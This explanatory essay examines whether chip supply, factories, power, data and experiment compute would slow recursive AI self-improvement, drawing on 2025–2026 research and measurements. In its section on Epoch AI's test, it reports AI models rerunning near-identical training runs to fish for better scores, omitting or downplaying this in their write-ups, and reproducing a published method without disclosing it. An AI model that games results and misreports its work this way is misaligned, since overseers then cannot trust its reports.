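# Would robots and industrial capacity limit recursive self-improvement in AI?

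## What are recursive self-improvement and the industrial bottleneck?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. Part of this work is pure software. A better training method is a few files that a company can copy in seconds. The rest is physical. AI runs on chips, chips need buildings and electricity, and whatever AI does outside a computer needs a machine or a person to carry it out. For now, mostly humans build the chips, facilities and machines. The industrial bottleneck is the delay that this building work could cause, either in AI's own improvement or in its effects on the world.

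### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and people would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition, which quotations often drop, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the full sentence in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

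Writers now differ in how strictly they use "recursive self-improvement". *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that this has not happened yet. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term much more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon peter out. The broader sense suits a question about bottlenecks, because the dispute is about loops in which people still do physical work such as pouring concrete. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability, which the loop may or may not produce.

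In the inclusive sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they would earlier have gained in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the figure, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic, which commissioned METR's report, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

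Self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could improve on its own design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the self-improvement loop can fade if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some input other than intelligence runs short. Their rough calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Photocopiers created a similar loop, and no explosion followed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library. Xerox's own engineers must have benefited too, so the copier helped, very slightly, to improve copiers.

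Some people who follow AI closely expect something similar here, though on a larger scale. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden take-off. The futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a middle view. It argues that the loop could in principle make growth faster than exponential, with the growth rate itself rising, but that friction in finite systems typically turns such growth into an S-curve.

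### Three loops and how long they take

Good's 1965 loop covered only design, but an AI also needs chips, and chips need factories, so there is more than one loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might cope with very advanced AI. All three loops raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. A company that learns to get the same result from half as many chips has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

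In the software loop, AI takes over the work of the researchers and engineers at AI companies. It improves the algorithms, the training data and the adjustments that developers make after the main training run, all without new hardware. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a new leading model and much less for fine-tuning an existing one. The loop can also run in seconds when a model redesigns its own scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

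In the chip technology loop, AI takes over semiconductor research from the scientists and engineers at firms such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Each new chip does more, while the number of factories stays the same. One turn of the loop takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their plants and then make enough chips to matter. The wait depends on the kind of advance. A factory can often start on a new NVIDIA design straight away, but an advance at ASML requires building and installing new machines first. Ord thinks a full successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced printing method now in use, would take decades.

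The chip production loop adds physical labour. AI-controlled robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the chip factories. The extra chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots to build more factories. Each turn of this loop takes years because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to start in this order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. Software is the easiest to automate because AI companies already hold the data on how their own staff work. Chip engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship inside other firms, and testing a new idea in chip-making requires a physical experiment. Chip production has to wait for advanced robotics. But the three researchers roughly estimate that software, the quickest loop, is the least likely to accelerate on its own, and that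 chip production, the slowest, is the most likely.

They also argue that the slow loops might not stay slow, because AI that has improved through software could invent faster ways to build a factory. How much this helps depends on why factories take years to build. Better planning can reduce idle time between contractors, but it does less to shorten the time concrete takes to cure or officials take to approve permits.

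### The industrial explosion and doubling time

Robots that could build chip factories could presumably build other factories too, including the ones that make robots. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production that would occur as robots and factories build more robots and factories. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), many plants each make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce the whole set. The usual shorthand, "self-replicating robots", is a little misleading because no single robot copies itself.

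Industry has used machines since the eighteenth century without growing explosively. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this is because machines have always needed workers. An owner who keeps adding machines without adding people soon gets little for the money, so the supply of labour limits industrial growth. If capable AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled manual work, labour would no longer limit growth, and production could keep doubling until something else ran short. Growth would start gradually, because people would still have to help build the first such robots.

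Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, largely because AI models can be copied faster than robots can be built. Once a company has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them. Robot technology also improves more slowly. Its efficiency doubles perhaps every one to four years, by Forethought's guess, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms.

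The standard measure for growth of this kind is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example. Suppose that a set of automated factories can build another set of the same size in two years, and that the owners assign three quarters of them to this task while the rest make other goods. Two years later there are 1.75 factories for every one at the start. That corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 0.28 a year. Dividing 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by the growth rate gives the doubling time:

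0.69 / 0.28 ≈ 2.5 years.

Doubling time differs from the time one turn of a loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per turn. If a loop takes two years per turn and multiplies its output sixteenfold each time, that is four doublings per turn, so the doubling time is six months. The first new output still takes two years to arrive. A long construction lag, the time between committing materials to a factory and its first output, therefore makes a fast start unlikely but is compatible with very fast growth later.

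### Two questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether industry will hold AI back may be asking either whether the physical world limits how capable AI becomes, or whether it limits how fast capable AI changes the world.

A made-up case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that the software loop works well, and that the AI in existing data centres improves a hundredfold in a single year, measured in effective compute. This is modest compared with one scenario sketched by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in which software stalls after a gain of about a thousandfold. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world last doubled over six years. At that pace, it would grow by about 12% in the same year. Physical constraints would have greatly limited the AI's effects while doing little to limit its capability. The AI might know how to build a far better factory, and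 it could give human workers better instructions, but it would have only slightly more robots to build with than the year before.

The reverse could also happen. If gains from software ran out, further progress in AI would have to wait for new chip factories. Existing models might still be good enough to plan production and control robots, in which case their effects would keep spreading without gains in capability.

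Cunningham and colleagues make a similar split in their economic model, between the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms and the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop, so algorithmic progress can accelerate while output does not. The obstacle they consider is a lack of training data for practical skills, but a lack of robots could hold output back in much the same way.

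An intermediate case is an AI that someone has worked out how to make but nobody has the hardware to run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this case by comparing the computing power that a given level of capability requires with the amount that existing power supplies, cooling and data centres can support. Its worked example assumes that the supported amount grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, doubling about every 2.8 years. This is slow compared with recent experience. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling every seven months.

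Over a longer period, the two questions are connected, because an industrial explosion would produce more power plants and chip factories, giving AI more computing power to improve with. If software had run out of easy gains by then, slow industrial growth could also slow AI progress.

Most positions answer one or both of these questions. Some people think software alone can make AI far more capable than any human, on roughly the chips it already has. Others think hardware limits AI progress, because AI cannot for long outgrow the data centres and power supplies people can build. A third view, held by MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that industry delays the effects, perhaps by years, and then grows very fast, with output doubling every few years or even every few months. Some economists expect hard-to-automate tasks to keep growth ordinary, because as machines make some goods cheap, the work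 machines cannot do takes up a larger share of the economy and slows overall growth.

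## Can AI keep improving on the chips it already has?

An AI company that stopped buying chips could still improve its software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that software improvements alone could set off a runaway loop once AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers. Suppose the company's data centres can run 100,000 of these AI researchers. If they find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, the same data centres can run 200,000 without anyone building a factory, and the larger team can then look for further savings.

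But savings get harder to find. If the next one takes three times as much work as the last, even a team twice the size would need longer to find it.

### The returns to research

Researchers at Forethought and elsewhere express this as a ratio, often written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and research input is all the research done so far.

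Suppose that the AI researchers need six months to double the total research behind their software, and that r is 1.2. Efficiency then rises by a factor of 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but the same chips can now run 2.3 times as many researchers, so it takes 6 × 2/2.3 ≈ 5.2 months. If r is 0.7, efficiency rises only 1.62 times, and the next doubling takes 6 × 2/1.62 ≈ 7.4 months. Here are the first five doublings of research in each case:

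| Doubling of research | r = 1.2: months taken | r = 1.2: efficiency reached | r = 0.7: months taken | r = 0.7: efficiency reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 12 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 28 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 64 | 13.8 | 11 |

With r at 1.2, efficiency is 64 times its starting level after about 23 months. With r at 0.7, it is 11 times its starting level after 47 months. Progress in the second case continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at exactly 1, every doubling would take six months and growth would be exponential.

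Ord adapts a model from growth economics that separates two reasons why returns might be weak. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 2^β times harder. In this model r is λ/β, so if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. The dividing line is still r = 1, but duplication makes the acceleration gentler than in the table.

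Ord adds that such a model describes an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence, because the copies get cheaper but not cleverer. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making the AI itself cleverer.

### What the estimates rest on

Estimating r requires knowing how fast efficiency has risen and how fast research input has grown. Efficiency is easier to measure. A standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year. If research input had grown 2.5-fold a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have doubled about 1.3 times a year, and r would be 1.6/1.3, or about 1.2.

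The answer depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. With the same illustrative growth in research, r would be between 3 and 4.5. But this figure measures how quickly developers reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Companies that are behind can copy published methods and train on the leading models' outputs, while a self-improvement loop at the frontier would have no one ahead of it to copy.

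Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated r at between 0.8 and 3.5 across several areas of AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted estimates like these to account for, among other things, progress that does not show up as efficiency. According to Forethought, they arrived at 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of cognitive input (the researchers' work, not the chips they use), with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

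Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give roughly even odds that the software loop would accelerate on its own, compared with about 80% for the chip production loop. Both figures leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

If the loop does accelerate, software may be able to improve a great deal before it reaches a limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that developers will need about 10^29 operations to train the first AI that matches top human experts. A human brain uses roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, which suggests that a hundred-thousandfold gain in training efficiency is physically possible. They guess, with very wide uncertainty, that software could then improve another ten-millionfold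 beyond the brain. The two gains together would be a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings.

### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a tenth as much computing power for experiments.

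Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research compute is the computing power that a company uses for experiments rather than to serve customers. In this formula, progress becomes ten times as fast if labour and research compute both grow tenfold, but only 3.5 times as fast if labour alone does. Increasing labour alone a hundredfold makes progress 13 times as fast, and increasing it a thousandfold makes progress 45 times as fast. A fixed supply of chips therefore slows progress a great deal but sets no upper limit on its speed, because with enough thought researchers could get by on very few experiments.

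That may be too generous. Another simple formula makes thinking a poorer substitute for testing:

speed of software progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/research compute)

Labour and research compute both start at 1. Tenfold labour now makes progress 2.0 times as fast, and hundredfold labour makes it 2.2 times as fast. No amount of labour can raise this multiple above 1/0.45, which is also about 2.2. In this case, a lack of chips would hold back the AI researchers almost from the start.

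Even under the more generous formula, holding chips fixed lowers r. AI companies have usually added researchers and chips together. Suppose that doubling both has produced 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Doubling only the researchers would then produce 0.55 × 1.2, or 0.66, doublings, and the loop would fade. For the loop to accelerate on fixed chips, doubling both would have to produce more than 1.8 doublings. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is for cognitive input alone, so it already excludes the contribution of chips. But such an estimate depends on how much past progress is credited to people and how much to chips, and the historical record does not separate the two cleanly.

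Specialists disagree widely about how much research compute limits AI progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that they would need to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic has written that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed among its own staff, which would mean working something like forty times as fast. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, computing power is the only limit on the pace.

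Eth and Davidson accept that the computing power needed for experiments is a bottleneck, but think that AI researchers might find ways around it. The most direct way is to make training more efficient. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Effective research compute then grows along with labour, even without new chips. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully and stop failing ones sooner.

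This works much better if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test each idea on the largest model they can train, every test still takes up most of the company's chips.

Some of the past progress in AI that looks like pure software improvement depended on more hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. At the scale on which researchers introduced it in 2017, its estimated advantage was 91 times. A team confined to the smallest experiments would have badly underrated the transformer, and if computing power had stopped growing at that scale, most of the gain would never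 have arrived. Past values of r may therefore overstate how much software would improve on fixed chips.

If computing power stopped growing today, companies would still have far more of it than researchers had in 2017. They could keep testing ideas at the current scale, but they would miss out on ideas that help only at a larger scale.

### Missing data

Improving AI also requires training data. In mathematics and programming, AI can make much of this data itself. A model can generate many problems, try to solve them, and use the answers that pass an automatic check to train its successor. It is unclear how well this would work in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

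Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that even AI research includes a lot of work of this second kind. Researchers need a feel for which experiments are worth running and need to know how to keep an enormous computing cluster working. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. A more efficient learner could do more with the existing data, but it couldn't learn from data that don't exist. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed thinks the recording would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Delays like these could stretch the take-off by several years.

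Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. He told the AI news site Transformer that a shortage of human expertise already limits this work. For example, to train a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire.

Davidson expects the problem to be solved quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed far more practice, so a much better way of learning must be possible. If AI researchers found it, they might need only small samples of real-world data to check that it worked. AI companies also have money to spend on the problem, and already pay billions of dollars a year for outside data.

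The human example shows that a learner can need much less data, which answers part of Reed's argument, but it doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has recorded. Unrecorded knowledge is a smaller problem for the software loop, since AI companies already hold data on their own staff's work. It is a bigger problem for AI that has to learn chip manufacturing, as in Reed's example of TSMC. Physical learning can also be slow. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but safety and practical considerations limited how fast self-driving cars could learn on the road, and that work took decades.

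The data bottleneck also adds to the demand for chips. Transformer cites guesses that companies use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. If the stock of chips is fixed, generating data leaves less computing power for experiments.

Ord draws a related distinction between efficiency and ability. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In other areas, a model might plateau even with unlimited effective compute. The software loop could then reach its limit and still produce an AI that is excellent at programming but mediocre at work that is hard to score.

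### The time each turn takes

The table above assumes that each efficiency gain is used immediately. If the pattern in the r = 1.2 column continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. On a graph, the curve would approach a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, at that date. Nobody expects a real system to reach infinity, but economic models of self-improvement commonly produce an asymptote when growth accelerates. Some writers take it as a sign of how sudden the change could be.

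In August 2026 Ord showed that the result depends on ignoring the generation time, which is how long each step of the loop takes. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to train the next model before it can start work. Each step adds a finite amount, so the loop can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if it completes infinitely many steps before then. That is possible only if the time per step shrinks towards zero.

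The turns also have to shorten fast enough. If successive turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they total 2 years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each turn is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The gain per turn can be small and shrinking, as long as the gains add up without bound, but even an enormous gain per turn won't produce an asymptote if the turns shorten too slowly.

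Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI running on those computers does all the work of making them faster. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. This happens only because Solomonoff assumed that the time per doubling could shrink without limit.

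Training time probably sets a minimum interval between new models. In the r = 1.2 case, the sixth doubling of research would take 3.0 months, about as long as it takes to train a new leading model. From then on, the AI researchers would be ready for a new model sooner than the company could train one. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility of shortening the training, but Ord expects the savings to run out at some point. If the minimum stayed at three months and each model were 2.3 times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise about 28-fold a year. That is extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, with a short, constant doubling time.

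Ord therefore sketches an intelligence explosion that starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter, holds a steady machine pace for a while, and then levels off. This doesn't make the process safe. Even without an asymptote, AI that made research ten times as fast would give the world a decade of progress every year.

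By the same mathematics, measuring r today cannot establish whether growth will run away, because that also depends on the returns at every later level of capability. A company that measured an r of 1.2 this year would have some evidence for acceleration, but r could drop below 1 once the easy gains were gone.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

AI companies now publish some figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed approach that lists more than sixty research tasks and scores how far current AI automates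 each one, from 0 to 5.

If AI did its 26% of the work without taking up anyone's time, and the staff moved over to the remaining 74%, the work as a whole would get done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. With research compute fixed, software progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast, by Greenblatt's formula.

METR estimated a much higher speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.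 Part of the gap between 1.2 and 1.9 could come from AI's help with work that it does not lead, and another part could come from more chips.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. Tadepalli's objection concerns the chips that run experiments. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. The formula gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, which reduces the 80% to 44%. On this view,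 if Anthropic had stopped adding chips a year ago, a large part of the speed-up would not have happened, even with AI writing most of the code.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated, so a company evidently doesn't need ever larger training runs to make better models. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies use a great deal of computing power to discover a better method and much less to train the model that uses it. Software progress can then be the main source of improvement and still depend heavily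 on chips.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could make such a discovery by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

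Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own.

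Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly finds, in two case studies, that AI agents make progress where success is easy to check but still struggle with open-ended research.

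The models in Epoch AI's test were limited less by chips than by a lack of good ideas, persistence with the right ones and honest reporting. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs could run 800 projects the size of the test every day. Better software could reduce all three weaknesses. If it does, companies will have far more ideas worth testing, and a shortage of chips for experiments will matter more. Until then, people have to check each result, so running more AI researchers on the same chips gives people more to check.

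## How much would chip factories and power supply slow AI progress?

If AI companies run out of easy software gains, or find that new ideas need larger experiments, further progress will take more computing power. Forethought uses an estimate that hardware and software together have recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling every nine months. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold growth is 40% of tenfold growth. If software stopped improving today and the supply of chips stayed on trend, AI would therefore progress at about 40% of its recent pace. Computing power would still grow about a hundredfold in five years.

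For a while, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, faster than the supply of chips. Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, attribute part of this growth to longer training runs. Without the increase in length, they estimate that computing power would have grown 2.5-fold to threefold a year, close to the growth in chip supply. Companies gain little by extending a run much beyond a few months, because they could start later with better chips and methods.

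### From an order to a working chip

In an AI chip, logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data. Manufacturers join the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The finished chips then need a data centre with enough electricity to run them.

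The wait depends on how much a company wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What a company needs | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in production | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
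| More equipment in an existing chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Equipping an existing factory takes two years, mainly because lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install them and adjust the process until most of the chips work. A new factory also needs permits and a building. For power, Epoch AI deliberately chose a figure at the low end of the two to six years that the largest American plants have historically taken to build. Some projects go much faster, such as the Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's company xAI finished in 122 days.

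Many of these jobs can overlap, so the total wait is closer to the time the longest one takes than to the sum. For example, a utility can build a power plant while TSMC makes the chips. Long lead times don't limit growth by themselves, since companies can order years ahead, but they do prevent a quick response to a surprise. If an AI company made a breakthrough tomorrow, its chips for the next two years would have to come mostly from factories and machines that others had already ordered.

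Epoch AI argues that long lead times will slow growth anyway, because investors want to see the returns on one round of spending before they pay for the next. It estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. These longer waits would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030, the date spending trends pointed to, to about 2035. So far, investors have not waited this long. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

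### The tightest step in late 2026

Memory is currently the tightest step in making AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), because four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded quickly, and Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a projection that its packaging capacity would rise from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to at least 120,000 by the end of 2026. Techsoda's consultancy note *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* forecasts that the packaging shortfall will narrow from 20% to 10% over the same period.

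As packaging constraints eased, the same four designers bought up nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines. Memory is scarce partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory now makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

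Spending more doesn't quickly increase the supply of chips. The newsletter upcurious estimates in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips takes about 170,000 memory wafers and 55,000 logic wafers. It also says that memory makers have no factory floor left for more machines, so they have to finish new buildings first.

Advanced logic has been easier to get, because phones and personal computers use it too. AI chips took only about 12% of leading-edge logic in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so their designers could outbid other customers without waiting for new factories. That is getting harder as AI orders grow. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). In October the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left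 its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

That budget is already a record, at $60 billion to $64 billion. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company has nearly 25 building projects under way. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. An extra factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the call. TSMC may have begun planning that factory before the call, and the company already makes chips in Tainan, but the schedule suggests that an experienced builder can beat Epoch AI's four to five years.

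Lithography may be the next bottleneck. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110 machines. At that pace, output would double every 2.6 years. ASML is also cutting the time to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

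ASML still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). The size of the gap is uncertain because customers can still change their plans. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who thinks TSMC could get 38 EUV machines in 2027 but would want about 45.

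2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, identifies EUV machines as the tightest bottleneck for 2028 to 2030. It assumes that ASML will make only about 100 machines a year by 2030, but ASML will pass that number in 2028 if it goes ahead with its second expansion.

According to the same notes, power and data centres were the bottleneck in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI names packaging and then memory, but its data cover only the parts of the chip, so the two accounts are compatible. Power has delayed some projects. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, after four to five years of work. However, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is nearly as fast as the growth in new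 chips, so power doesn't appear to be the main limit at present. But a record at one site is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find electricity for hundreds of them.

The leading AI companies can also increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case in which their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A slowdown in chip production might therefore take several years to affect the leading companies.

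### Better chips and more chips

Computing power can grow through better chips, more chips, or both. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the supplier Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPU chips by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while the total computing power it shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter, and most of the growth came from making more chips.

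Counting operations per second can understate how much chips have improved. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in operations per second grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and fast links between chips, and newer hardware improves both.

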